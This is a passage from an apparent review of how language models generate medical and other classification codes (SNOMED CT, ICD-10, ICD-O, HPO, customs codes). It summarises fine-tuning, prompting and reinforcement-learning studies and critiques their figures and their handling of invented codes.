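The paper's conclusion says that about a third of erroneous codes break format rules, which does not match its own tables. This is probably a mix-up of denominators. Malformed identifiers average 36% of all distinct identifiers across the nine combinations in the table, but nearly 100% of the nonexistent ones. The conclusion also says that 4.5% of erroneous codes are retired, although the table gives that figure as a share of all distinct identifiers. The text also misstates the highest rate for distinct identifiers as 52.5%, while the table has 55.0%.

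The difference affects how well a format check would work as a filter. According to the tables, the check would catch nearly all the nonexistent identifiers but none of the retired codes or real extension codes. If only a third of the bad identifiers broke a format rule, it would miss most of them.

### How far the results can be trusted

All of the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system. They re-annotated the test data with a commercial system that the paper identifies as Emtelligent's own product, and this product then scored far higher than the language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the new annotations and removed 13% of them, some wrongly. The researchers acknowledge that the re-annotation favours their product and call its score an upper bound instead of a fair comparison.

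The bias affects the accuracy figures much more than the invention rates, because whether a code such as 271057005 exists depends on the SNOMED CT release, not on who annotated the summaries. The annotations could still affect the invention rates for marked phrases, since they determined which phrases the models had to code. All the summaries come from one collection, so the blood-test results may partly reflect how its doctors write.

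*Are Today's Large Language Models Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding* (Schmid, Salgado and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems when it tested seven older models on 22 items from a German COVID-19 dataset. Every model invented some answers. ChatGPT-4o did best, giving both the right name and the right identifier in 31% of its outputs. With only 22 items, the percentages are rough.

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built a set of artificial patient records. They asked Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, to extract diagnoses from medical exam questions and suggest an ICD-10-CM code for each. Of 53,746 diagnoses, 83.2% had a real, billable code. Another 5.0% had no code, which under the researchers' procedure means that Kimi had suggested none. Between 8% and 12% of the codes it suggested were therefore not billable codes in the 2025 list. The researchers kept the valid ICD-10-CM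 codes but discarded all of Kimi's SNOMED CT identifiers and used software to match the names to the catalogue instead.

No comparable SNOMED CT results seem to have appeared for models newer than the three Born and colleagues tested. The closest evidence is Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026), a benchmark in which models assign ICD-10-CM codes to 2,755 patient records. The scores are from October 29, 2026.

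| Model in Born and colleagues' study | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.1% | Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | GPT-6 Astra | 48.5% |

Coding has improved in the Claude models but not in OpenAI's. Newer Claude models aren't always better, though, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 49.8%. These scores are also weak evidence about invented codes, because most of the errors were diagnoses that the model left out. A model could get better at finding diagnoses and still invent as many SNOMED CT identifiers as before.

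### Telling three explanations apart

At least three things could make a model give a code from the wrong system or release. They call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Error it would fit | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar codes compete in the model's memory | C43.5 instead of C44.5 for a melanoma in ICD-O | Training on examples that contrast the two systems |
| Training text does not label versions | A SNOMED CT code that editors retired years ago | Training text that names the release next to each code |
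| The model misreads the instruction | 787-2, the LOINC code for MCV | A clearer prompt or worked examples |

Misreading is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers only have to change the prompt. Qwen3-32B improved when given five examples, which supports this explanation for ICD-O. It fits GPT-5.2's LOINC codes less well, because the model gave them for some phrases even though Born and colleagues' prompt for marked phrases named SNOMED CT several times and included three sample identifiers. Asking the model which system 787-2 belongs to would help show why. If it answers LOINC, it can tell the systems apart and failed to follow the instruction, but if it answers SNOMED CT, it has confused the two.

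Testing the version explanation requires codes that editors withdrew well before the model's training data ended. Z68.1 would be a poor choice, because the training data of a model trained before October 2026 could not reflect its withdrawal. If the cause is text that doesn't label codes by release, models should give a retired code more often when it still appears on many web pages and its replacement appears on few. Naming the release in the prompt should help little, since the model would never have learned which codes belong to which release.

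*Bridging the Version Gap* (2026), a study of automatic ICD coding, reports that models trained for one version of ICD do not transfer to others, but that training on several versions together improves predictions, especially for rare codes. This suggests that old versions in the training data are not harmful in themselves. The study measures how well models predict codes, so it does not show whether training on several versions also makes them give more retired codes.

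Competition between similar codes is the hardest cause to isolate, because systems with similar codes also tend to cover the same diseases and appear in the same documents. Researchers could separate these factors by inventing two small code systems for the same set of concepts and training a small model on both. In one version, the two codes for each concept would differ by a single character, and in the other they would look nothing alike. In both versions, each code would appear equally often and always with its system's name, so if the model mixed the systems more in the first version, the similarity of the codes would be the cause.

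## Fine-tuning on code catalogues: the German tumour-coding experiment

Training a model on the code catalogue is one remedy when it has memorised too little of a code system. Lenz and colleagues did this with German tumour codes. They chose models that can run on a hospital's own computers, because German privacy rules make it impractical to send patient records to a commercial service. The training removed almost all invalid answers, but the best model still got more than 40% of the ICD-10 codes and 60% of the ICD-O topography codes wrong.

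### Half a million questions from public catalogues

Lenz and colleagues built the training data by inserting terms from public German catalogues into fixed question templates, which produced 518,116 question-answer pairs. The data contain no patient records. The ICD-10 terms came from Alpha-ID, the alphabetical index of diagnoses, which often lists several synonyms for one disease. The other sources were the ICD-O catalogue and OPS, Germany's list of medical procedures.

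| Question | Share of the training data | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text a tumour diagnosis? | About 61% | 318,000 |
| What is the ICD-10 code? | About 31% | 159,000 |
| What is the ICD-O morphology code? | 5.4% | 28,000 |
| What is the ICD-O topography code? | 2.6% | 13,500 |

Half of the yes-or-no questions contained a tumour diagnosis. The rest included OPS treatments, which can look much like diagnoses because they use the same medical vocabulary.

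Lenz and colleagues did not test the models on morphology codes, but included them in training so that the models would learn to tell them from topography codes. Before fine-tuning, the models often failed to do this.

The training data had on average about 200 questions for each ICD-10 tumour code but only 34 for each ICD-O topography code.

### Eight models and 2,024 diagnoses

Lenz and colleagues trained eight open-weight (freely downloadable) models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for five epochs, or passes through the data. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains only pairs of small matrices, whose products are added to some of the model's large matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a pair of rank 16 (the dimension the two small matrices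 share) has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

The test set consisted of 2,024 different tumour descriptions that the University Cancer Center in Mainz had recorded in 2023 and 2024. The hospital's coders had access to the patient's records when they assigned the codes, but the models saw only the short description.

The table gives the results before and after training. Exact accuracy covers only valid answers.

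| Model | ICD-10: invalid | ICD-10: exact accuracy | ICD-O: invalid | ICD-O: exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.05% → 0.02% | 1.4% → 40.6% | 18.17% → 0.64% | 5.1% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.21% → 0.00% | 5.9% → 45.1% | 43.35% → 0.73% | 14.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.64% → 0.00% | 6.7% → 42.5% | 8.98% → 7.34% | 8.0% → 28.4% |
| Mistral NeMo | 3.17% → 0.08% | 9.2% → 48.4% | 3.12% → 1.04% | 14.3% → 31.6% |
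| Qwen3-14B | 0.96% → 0.00% | 16.8% → 48.7% | 0.80% → 0.00% | 14.7% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.49% → 0.01% | 12.6% → 42.9% | 22.18% → 0.42% | 20.3% → 26.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.53% → 0.06% | 7.4% → 47.8% | 8.87% → 0.07% | 19.4% → 24.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57% → 0.04% | 23.8% → 57.5% | 0.51% → 0.11% | 21.4% → 39.6% |

In ICD-10, the models learned a lot about the codes themselves as well as their format. Every model gained at least 30 percentage points in exact accuracy, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had given almost no invalid answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the smallest model was more accurate than the largest had been before it.

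In ICD-O, the models learned the format much better than the codes. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 43 invalid answers, 8 correct ones and 48 well-formed but wrong ones per 100 questions. After training, it gave 1 invalid answer, 27 correct ones and 72 well-formed but wrong ones. A program can flag invalid answers, but well-formed wrong codes look normal, so a registry that checks only flagged answers would get more wrong topography codes in its database from the trained model than from the untrained one.

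### The exception

According to the paper's abstract, malformed codes fell to 0% for all models. But Qwen3-8B still gave invalid answers to 7.34% of ICD-O questions at the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that did best on ICD-10. At the checkpoint that did best on ICD-O, after the first epoch, the rate was 11.29%, higher than before training.

A breakdown of these failures by tumour site gives only the range across the eight models. But the highest rates average 11.3% when weighted by the number of cases at each site, so they almost certainly all belong to Qwen3-8B after its first epoch. The model failed on 67% of questions about tumours of the blood and bone marrow, 34% for the eye, brain and nervous system, 15% for the urinary tract and 4% for the skin.

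One possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B answered with ICD-10 codes. ICD-10 gives benign and in-situ tumours codes beginning with D, but all ICD-O topography codes begin with C, so a search pattern for ICD-O would presumably reject the D codes. In the urinary tract group, ICD-O puts 80 of the test cases in the bladder category, C67, while ICD-10 puts only 53 there, so the other 27 probably have D codes. That is close to the number of invalid answers the model gave, about 25 cases or 15%. The study doesn't list the invalid answers, so this is a guess.

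### Gains and losses by tumour site

The overall figures hide large differences between sites. The table shows the median of the eight models for some of them.

| Tumours | System | Exact accuracy | Partial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ICD-10 | 3% → 59% | 83% → 88% |
| In situ, all sites | ICD-10 | 0.3% → 43% | 2% → 58% |
| Eye, brain and nervous system | ICD-10 | 5% → 11% | 63% → 90% |
| Skin | ICD-O | 3% → 32% | 41% → 51% |
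| Urinary tract | ICD-O | 33% → 17% | 81% → 87% |
| Blood and bone marrow | ICD-O | 2% → 0% | 15% → 0.6% |

Training can teach models a whole group of codes. The untrained models almost never found the right category for in-situ tumours, but the trained models found it more than half the time.

Training made the models less accurate on exact ICD-O codes for urinary tract tumours, even though they found the right category slightly more often. Interference from ICD-10 could also have caused this. Kidney cancer is C64 in ICD-10 but C64.9 in ICD-O, so a model trained mostly on ICD-10 codes might stop at C64, which would count as partially correct. But the codes for prostate cancer differ in the same way (C61 and C61.9), and exact accuracy for male genital tumours, which include prostate cancer, rose from 50% to 59%.

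Training also reduced the median model's correct answers for blood and bone marrow, a small group of 47 cases, to almost none. Their ICD-O category, C42, does not exist in ICD-10, so it could not have been the answer to any of the roughly 159,000 ICD-10 questions.

Skin tumours make up 37% of the ICD-O test, and median accuracy on them rose by 28 points. That alone would add about 10 points to the overall score, only slightly less than the typical model's total gain. A hospital with few skin cancers might therefore see much less improvement.

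### How much the descriptions allow

No model could get every code right, because some descriptions leave out information the code requires. "Lung cancer", for example, doesn't name the lobe. Lenz and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged that about 70% of the exact ICD-10 codes and 65% of the ICD-O codes could be derived from the text alone. For ICD-10, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 79%, so the sample size was probably about 100.

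The best model's 57.5% on ICD-10 is fairly close to this ceiling. Its partial accuracy, 83%, is within the range estimated for the category alone (81% to 94%). On ICD-O, the best model reached 39.6%, far below the 65% the descriptions allow.

A model can exceed these ceilings by guessing missing details correctly. If it coded every complete description correctly and guessed right on a third of the others, it would reach 80% on ICD-10.

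A more direct test is to score only the descriptions that contain everything needed to choose the code. Even with complete information, the trained models got only 51% to 69% of ICD-10 codes and 26% to 52% of ICD-O codes right.

However, the sample is too small for precise comparisons. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B got 53% of the sample's complete ICD-10 descriptions right but 24% of the whole test set. If 70% of all descriptions were complete and as easy as those in the sample, it should have scored at least 37% overall. The sample was probably easier than the rest of the test, at least for this model.

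Giving the models more of the patient's file would raise the highest accuracy they could reach. In *Automated Tumor International Classification of Diseases Coding of Real-World Pathology Reports*, Arzideh, Hosch and colleagues (2026) used self-hosted models to extract ICD-O codes from pathology reports, which normally describe a tumour in much more detail than a one-line diagnosis.

### Five examples instead of half a million

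Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so it requires far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Lenz and colleagues tested it with three and with five examples on the models that had not been fine-tuned. The table shows how five examples affected the ICD-O results, with exact accuracy again calculated only among valid answers.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
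|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Invalid | 18.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exact accuracy | 5.1% | 8.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Invalid | 9.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exact accuracy | 8.0% | 7.8% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invalid | 43.4% | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exact accuracy | 14.9% | 11.1% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invalid | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exact accuracy | 21.4% | 23.9% | 39.6% |

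For Qwen2.5-7B, five examples reduced invalid answers as much as training on half a million questions did. For Qwen3-8B, they reduced them much more than training did. But with five examples, neither model came near the accuracy it reached after fine-tuning, since five examples can't teach a whole catalogue. Across all eight models, five examples changed exact accuracy by between −4 and +3 points on ICD-O and between −1 and +4 points on ICD-10.

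Examples also reduce invalid answers less reliably than training does. With examples, Llama 3.1 8B still gave invalid answers to one ICD-O question in seven, and Mistral NeMo gave far more invalid answers on ICD-10 than it did without them.

The group's earlier work supports the same conclusion. In *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues (2025) tested eleven open models on 149 excerpts from urologists' notes. Examples sharply reduced the number of unusable answers when the models had to list the tumour diagnoses in a set data format. But almost all the models did best without examples in the next step, which was to give the first three characters of each ICD-10 code.

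When the examples in the prompt came from gynaecology, the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and EuroLLM 1.7B, did badly at coding urological tumours. The researchers concluded that these two models relied entirely on the codes in the prompt. A code copied from an example is valid but usually wrong for the tumour being coded.

The urology study also included BioMistral, a version of Mistral 7B with further training on medical texts. It coded no better than the original. Medical texts discuss diseases but seldom give their codes, so this fits the explanation that models need training data that pairs names with codes. The test was narrow, though, because more than two thirds of the excerpts concerned prostate cancer.

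### Reasoning before answering

Lenz and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Exact accuracy did not improve and often fell, while partial accuracy rose slightly. Reasoning may help a model work out that a tumour belongs in the lung category, but it can't supply a final digit the model never learned.

Thinking also did little to reduce invalid codes. Qwen3-32B's invalid rate on ICD-O fell only from 22% to 18%, and in some other cases the rate rose.

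Thinking was also more than 100 times slower. An answer took 7.9 to 37 seconds on average with thinking and 0.05 to 0.19 seconds without it. At the slowest averages, asking one question about every description in the test set would take almost 21 hours with thinking and about six minutes without it. The researchers therefore ran the thinking mode on only a tenth of the test data, which makes small differences in accuracy uncertain.

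The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would help a model fine-tuned on the catalogue, because the fine-tuned models answered immediately even with thinking switched on. Lenz and colleagues suggest that the training data caused this, since every example had nothing between the markers that open and close the reasoning. The models may have learned to leave the reasoning empty. A fair test would need training examples that include reasoning, such as identifying first the organ, then the category and finally the subcode.

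### One pass through the data

Most of the improvement came in the first epoch. Llama 3.1 8B went from 5.9% to 43.6% on ICD-10 after one pass through the data and peaked at 45.1% after two. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B did best on ICD-10 after one epoch.

One epoch included about 200 questions per ICD-10 code, so the result does not show that the models learned a code after seeing it once.

More repetition had mixed effects on ICD-O. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 39.6% after the first epoch to 46.1% after the third, while its ICD-10 score fell by about one point. But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B did best on ICD-O after the first epoch and then declined.

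Lenz and colleagues used the test data to pick each model's best epoch, which makes the published scores slightly too favourable. The effect on ICD-10 is probably small, because scores differ by no more than about three points between the epochs they report, while training raised them by 30 to 40 points.

### Catalogue language and doctors' language

Doctors often describe tumours in words that don't appear in any catalogue. One description in the Mainz data reads "PECA Unterkiefer links", where PECA is an unusual abbreviation for squamous cell carcinoma and the rest means "left lower jaw". The trained models recognised about 99% of the test descriptions as tumour diagnoses, and non-standard abbreviations like this one caused most of the errors.

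Lenz and colleagues checked whether the training also helped with another hospital's descriptions. They used HANCOCK, a collection of records from the university hospital in Erlangen that covers 763 patients with cancers of the mouth, throat and larynx (*A multimodal dataset for precision oncology in head and neck cancer*, 2025). After they removed every description that also appeared word for word in the training data or the Mainz test, 87 remained.

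On these, fine-tuning raised exact ICD-10 accuracy from 1–34% to 63–86%, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 5% to 77%. None of the fine-tuned models gave an invalid answer.

The trained models did far better on the Erlangen descriptions than on those from Mainz, and the type of tumour doesn't seem to be the reason. Most of the Erlangen descriptions concern the mouth and throat, but the trained models' median accuracy on tumours of the lip, mouth and throat in Mainz was only 27%. The Erlangen descriptions may have been closer to the catalogue's wording, since removing identical texts still leaves those that differ by a word or a comma. If so, the result mainly shows that the models memorised catalogue entries well. Comparing accuracy with each description's similarity to its nearest training example would show whether this is the case.

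Results from a different method also suggest that more varied wording would help. Lenz and colleagues cite work by Kreuzthaler, Pfeifer and Schulz, who coded short Austrian diagnoses by searching for the most similar text with a known code. They measured success with a weighted F1, in which common codes count for more. Two versions of the system scored 0.55 and 0.61 when searching only catalogue entries, and 0.86 and 0.87 when searching millions of diagnoses that hospitals had already coded. Lenz and colleagues' best model scored 0.62 on the same measure after training on catalogues alone, but its similarity to the Austrian catalogue scores could be a coincidence because the Austrian test covered all kinds of diagnoses.

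The models may also have learned less about ICD-O because they saw each topography code with fewer different descriptions. Lenz and colleagues point out that the ICD-O catalogue offers fewer synonyms than Alpha-ID.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment does not show which part of the training data produced the gains. Lenz and colleagues trained every model on the same mixture, so nobody knows whether the morphology questions reduced the confusion in ICD-O or whether topography questions alone would have done as well. The yes-or-no questions made up more than half of the data and may not have improved coding at all.

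Two further training runs would answer much of this. One would leave out the morphology questions. The other would keep all the questions but shuffle the codes among the diagnoses, so the model could learn what codes look like but not what they mean. If invalid answers fell just as far with shuffled codes, the fall could not be used to judge how much of the catalogue the models had learned.

The training settings may also have hurt the models' performance. Lenz and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune the settings for each model, and training was unstable for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. This may be why Qwen3-32B did worse on ICD-10 than Mistral NeMo, which has only 12 billion parameters. The effect of model size is also hard to judge, because the same LoRA configuration gives a larger model more parameters to train.

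Lenz and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, as Hu and colleagues had done. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that this works clearly worse than applying it to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, even when both versions have about the same number of trainable parameters. The comparison, which included Llama 3.1 8B, did not involve medical codes, but it suggests that the same catalogue data could produce higher accuracy with different settings.

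Even the best results are too low for coding without human review. Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploiting the ICD Catalogue for Teaching German Oncological Terminology*, a conference abstract on two of the models, that the accuracy is too low for reliable clinical use, especially for complete codes.

It is also unclear how many of the trained models' answers are real codes, because the search pattern also accepts nonexistent ones. Up to 59% of the trained models' valid ICD-10 answers were wrong, and some of those may not be in the catalogue. Lenz and colleagues have published the training data and the best checkpoints, so other researchers could give the models new diagnoses and look up every answer.

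## What other training experiments show about valid and correct codes

A model that has learned only the format of HPO codes will write "HP:" and seven digits, but the number will usually be wrong. If it has also memorised its training examples, it will give the right code for those but do no better on the rest of the catalogue. Only a rule that connects names with codes would help it with codes missing from the training data. The German tumour experiment can't show whether a model memorised the codes or learned a rule, because its training data covered the whole catalogue. Other researchers left some codes out of the training data.

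### Codes held back from training

Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 pairs of names and codes from each of three systems: HPO, the cell-component part of GO, and gene symbols. They turned each pair into five differently worded questions and trained a separate model for each system and direction for 20 epochs. They then tested the models on the trained pairs and on held-out pairs, about 18,600 for HPO, 1,600 for GO and 3,800 for gene symbols.

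| Task | Trained pairs: newly right | Unseen pairs: newly right | Unseen pairs: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO, name to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GO, name to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |

The model memorised most of the GO terms it saw in training, but its accuracy on unseen terms fell from 2.4% to 1.3%. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved only for gene symbols. The paper's headline figure of 13.9% overstates that gain because it doesn't subtract the answers that were right before training and wrong afterwards. With those subtracted, accuracy rose from about 23% to 31% in one direction and from 74% to 76% in the other.

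Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that gene symbols resemble the names they stand for, while HPO and GO numbers don't. They checked this by comparing the vectors that Llama 3.1 8B computes for names and codes. A protein's name was slightly closer to its own symbol than to other symbols (an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.48). HPO and GO names were no closer to their own codes than to other codes.

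This doesn't prove that the model learned a rule for abbreviating names. The held-back symbols were not in the fine-tuning data, but many of them were almost certainly in the pretraining data, and fine-tuning may only have made them easier to recall. Testing the model on gene symbols introduced after its pretraining data ended would settle the question, because it could not recall those.

The poor HPO result, which Pericharla and colleagues attribute to how rarely HPO identifiers appear in print, may be partly due to too few training updates. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained the same model with nearly the same settings on 800 HPO pairs, and it learned 71.9% of them. Four times as many pairs at the same batch size means four times as many updates, which may account for much of the gap. If so, rarity would slow memorisation but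 not prevent it. The comparison is not exact, because the later study excluded terms that have no annotations. It also counted a pair as learned once the model had got it right in any epoch, so the model may have lost some of those pairs by the end of training.

Before training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked the model for each identifier 50 times at temperature 1. If at least one answer was right, they said the model had latent knowledge of the pair. The model learned these pairs in 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest.

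The model was also trained on 400 GO pairs, with another 400 held back. Of the 379 held-back pairs it initially got wrong, it got 5.8% right at some point during training, and was more likely to do so for pairs where it had latent knowledge. Since GO numbers can't be worked out from the terms they identify, the training must have brought out identifiers that the model had partly memorised in pretraining.

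### Training on discharge summaries

A hospital needs a model that can read a whole discharge summary and list every code that applies. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of getting there with two small Qwen models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They began with prompts alone. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the codes that hospital coders had assigned to each summary. Reinforcement learning followed, with each answer's F1 as its reward: 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the precision and R the recall of the valid codes in the answer. A malformed answer, or one with no valid code between the markers, earns zero. The model writes eight answers to each summary, and the training method (GRPO, group relative policy optimisation) computes

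advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The table gives the larger model's micro-F1, which is F1 computed on the pooled codes from all summaries. MIMIC-III is an older collection of American hospital records with ICD-9 codes, and MIMIC-IV has ICD-10 codes. "Top 50" restricts the task to the 50 most common codes. The table also includes PLM-ICD, a classifier, for comparison.

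| Method | MIMIC-III, top 50 | MIMIC-III, all codes | MIMIC-IV, top 50 | MIMIC-IV, all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 18.2 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.6 | 45.8 | 73.0 | 52.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 56.5 | 73.6 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 73.5 | 56.6 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| PLM-ICD | 68.1 | 59.7 | 73.5 | 59.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added little on the 50 common codes but 7 to 11 points on the full lists. On MIMIC-III it raised recall from 39% to 51% and precision from 55% to 63%, so the higher recall didn't come simply from listing more codes.

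In the last stage, Wang and colleagues added hints to about half of the training prompts, naming up to five correct codes that the model had missed earlier. The hints hardly changed micro F1 but raised macro F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, by 0.6 points on both full lists. The trained model had still learned the common codes far better than the rare ones, and its macro F1 reached only 20% and 21%, compared with 28% and 24% for PLM-ICD.

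The test cannot show whether the model learned anything about unseen codes, because every code in the test also occurs in the training set. The data splits leave out every code with fewer than ten occurrences in training.

### Why the reward ignores invented codes

Because the parser drops invalid codes before scoring, F1 can't show which problems the training solved. With the simplest prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model had a precision of 53% and a recall of 5.5% on MIMIC-III's common codes. Recall may have been low because the parser dropped many of the model's codes or because the model listed very few. The rise in F1 to 72.6 after fine-tuning could therefore include a large drop in invented codes or almost no drop.

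The reward also ignores invented codes. An answer that contains them gets the same reward as an otherwise identical answer without them, so the reward doesn't train the model to leave them out. The limit of 196 tokens per answer gives a weak incentive to do so, since invented codes take up room that correct ones could use.

Wang and colleagues have released their code and checkpoints, so anyone with access to the hospital data could rerun each stage and count what the parser discards.

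### New tokens in place of ICD codes

The ICD hierarchy sometimes separates diseases that belong together. Mesothelioma of the pleura, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, is C45.0, while the fluid it causes there is in the chapter on respiratory diseases. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ICD Codes*, trained models to write a different identifier for each code, one built from its meaning. They call the method SemICD. It works in four steps:

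1. A program writes a short profile of each ICD code with its chapter, block, category, description and synonyms.
2. An embedding model turns each profile into a vector, so that codes with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into at most 128 groups, divides each group again in the same way, and then does so once more.
4. The three group numbers become three new tokens in the model's vocabulary. If several codes end up with the same three numbers, each gets an extra token.

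Acute systolic heart failure (I50.21) becomes 40, 109, 0, acute diastolic heart failure (I50.31) becomes 40, 109, 1, and chronic systolic heart failure (I50.22) becomes 40, 110, 0. In ICD-10-CM, I50.21 shares more leading characters with I50.22 than with I50.31, but in the new identifiers the two acute forms share their first two numbers.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with training the same models to write ICD codes directly. The table shows micro-F1.

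| Model | MIMIC-III: ICD codes | MIMIC-III: SemICD | MIMIC-IV: ICD codes | MIMIC-IV: SemICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.15 | 53.65 | 53.40 | 56.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.41 | 57.69 | 58.17 | 59.51 |
| Gemma3-1B | 49.16 | 52.96 | 48.54 | 56.54 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.08 | 56.58 | 57.14 | 58.87 |

The gains range from 1.34 to 8.00 points, but 8.00 is an outlier. The next largest gain is 3.80, and Gemma3-1B did unusually badly with ordinary codes on MIMIC-IV.

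Constrained decoding limited both versions to valid codes, so all the gains came from choosing better among them. The experiment did not test whether the new tokens would reduce invented codes in free generation.

The comparison also changes two things at once. SemICD models practised turning profiles into identifiers and identifiers into profiles, while the models that wrote ICD codes had no such exercises. Cheng and colleagues tested variants of the system with Qwen3-0.6B on MIMIC-IV:

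| Version | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ICD codes | 53.40 |
| Full SemICD | 56.35 |
| SemICD without the profile exercises | 54.30 |
| The same identifiers, shuffled among the codes | 53.74 |
| One new token per code | 54.00 |

Less than a third of the gain remains without the exercises, and almost none remains when the exercises are kept but the identifiers are shuffled. Most of the gain seems to depend on having both meaningful identifiers and practice with profiles. The experiments lack an obvious control, in which the models that write ICD codes do the same exercises with ordinary codes. SemICD's advantage might be smaller against those models.

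Identifiers with shared tokens raised micro-F1 by fewer points for the rarest codes than for moderately common ones. It rose from 37.7 to 41.7 for codes that occur 101 to 500 times in the training data, but only from 3.5 to 4.2 for those that occur 1 to 10 times, which make up about 70% of the list. If shared tokens let a model apply what it knows about common codes to rare ones, the rarest should have gained the most. The better identifiers helped the model learn codes from moderate numbers of examples but didn't make up for a lack of examples.

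### Small and synthetic training sets

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku on 67 outpatient notes raised its F1 from 40.6 to 56.9 when it wrote each code followed by its description. Because 67 notes can't teach a model 72,000 billable codes, most of this gain must come from using knowledge the model already had, for instance by learning which diagnoses coders include.

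Training on the same 67 notes with only codes in the answers reduced the model's F1 from 32.7 to zero. The study doesn't explain the drop or report what the model wrote instead. Training with only descriptions gave almost no improvement (10.3 to 11.0). With training sets this small, the form of the answer evidently matters a great deal.

Companies with patient records often can't use them for training because a model may memorise private details. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* avoids this risk by using synthetic notes, which a language model wrote to match randomly chosen codes. Fine-tuning on these notes raised Llama 3-70B's F1 score from 0.193 to 0.736 on CPT procedure codes and from 0.180 to 0.704 on ICD-10-CM.

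The test notes came from the same synthetic process, so these scores don't show how the model would do on notes written by doctors. The model did worse in a smaller check, in which clinical experts reviewed the ICD-10-CM labels on 100 synthetic charts and rejected those they thought wrong. Its F1 was 0.44 against the remaining labels. It found 86% of the accepted codes, but only about a third of the codes it listed were among them. This may understate the model's precision, because the experts only judged labels that the labelling process had proposed, and a correct code missing from those labels would count as an error. The researchers, who work for the health technology company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, don't report how many of the model's codes were invalid.

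One training experiment outside medicine used customs codes. American importers must give each product a ten-digit code, and the first six digits are the same worldwide. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on more than 18,000 rulings by the American customs authority and tested it on 200 others.

| Model | All ten digits right | First six digits right |
|---|---|---|
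| ATLAS (fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B) | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 25.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro-Thinking | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, not fine-tuned | 2.1% | 20.7% |

The fine-tuned model, ATLAS, leads GPT-5 almost entirely on the last four digits, which are specific to the United States. On the first six digits, it leads by only four products out of 200. When ATLAS had those six digits right, it completed the code correctly 70% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-5. Training that mainly taught a list of American codes would produce this pattern. The rulings cover only 2,992 different codes, about six rulings each, so most of the codes in the test probably also appeared in training.

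The absolute scores warrant caution. GPT-4o-mini wrote the test's product descriptions after seeing the ruling and the correct code, and it may have included details that an importer wouldn't think to mention. Yuvraj and Devarakonda both work for Flexify.AI, which sells a tariff tool. The general models they compared with ATLAS are now more than a year old. As in most of these studies, the scoring doesn't separate real but wrong codes from invented ones.

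### Training on facts the model does not know

One argument against teaching a model codes this way is that if training repeatedly rewards answers the model had no basis for, it may learn to give unfounded answers in general.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, gave this worry its best-known test. They used questions about people, places and works from Wikidata, and called a fact unknown if Google's PaLM 2 never answered correctly in repeated attempts with different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and its accuracy on separate test questions closely followed

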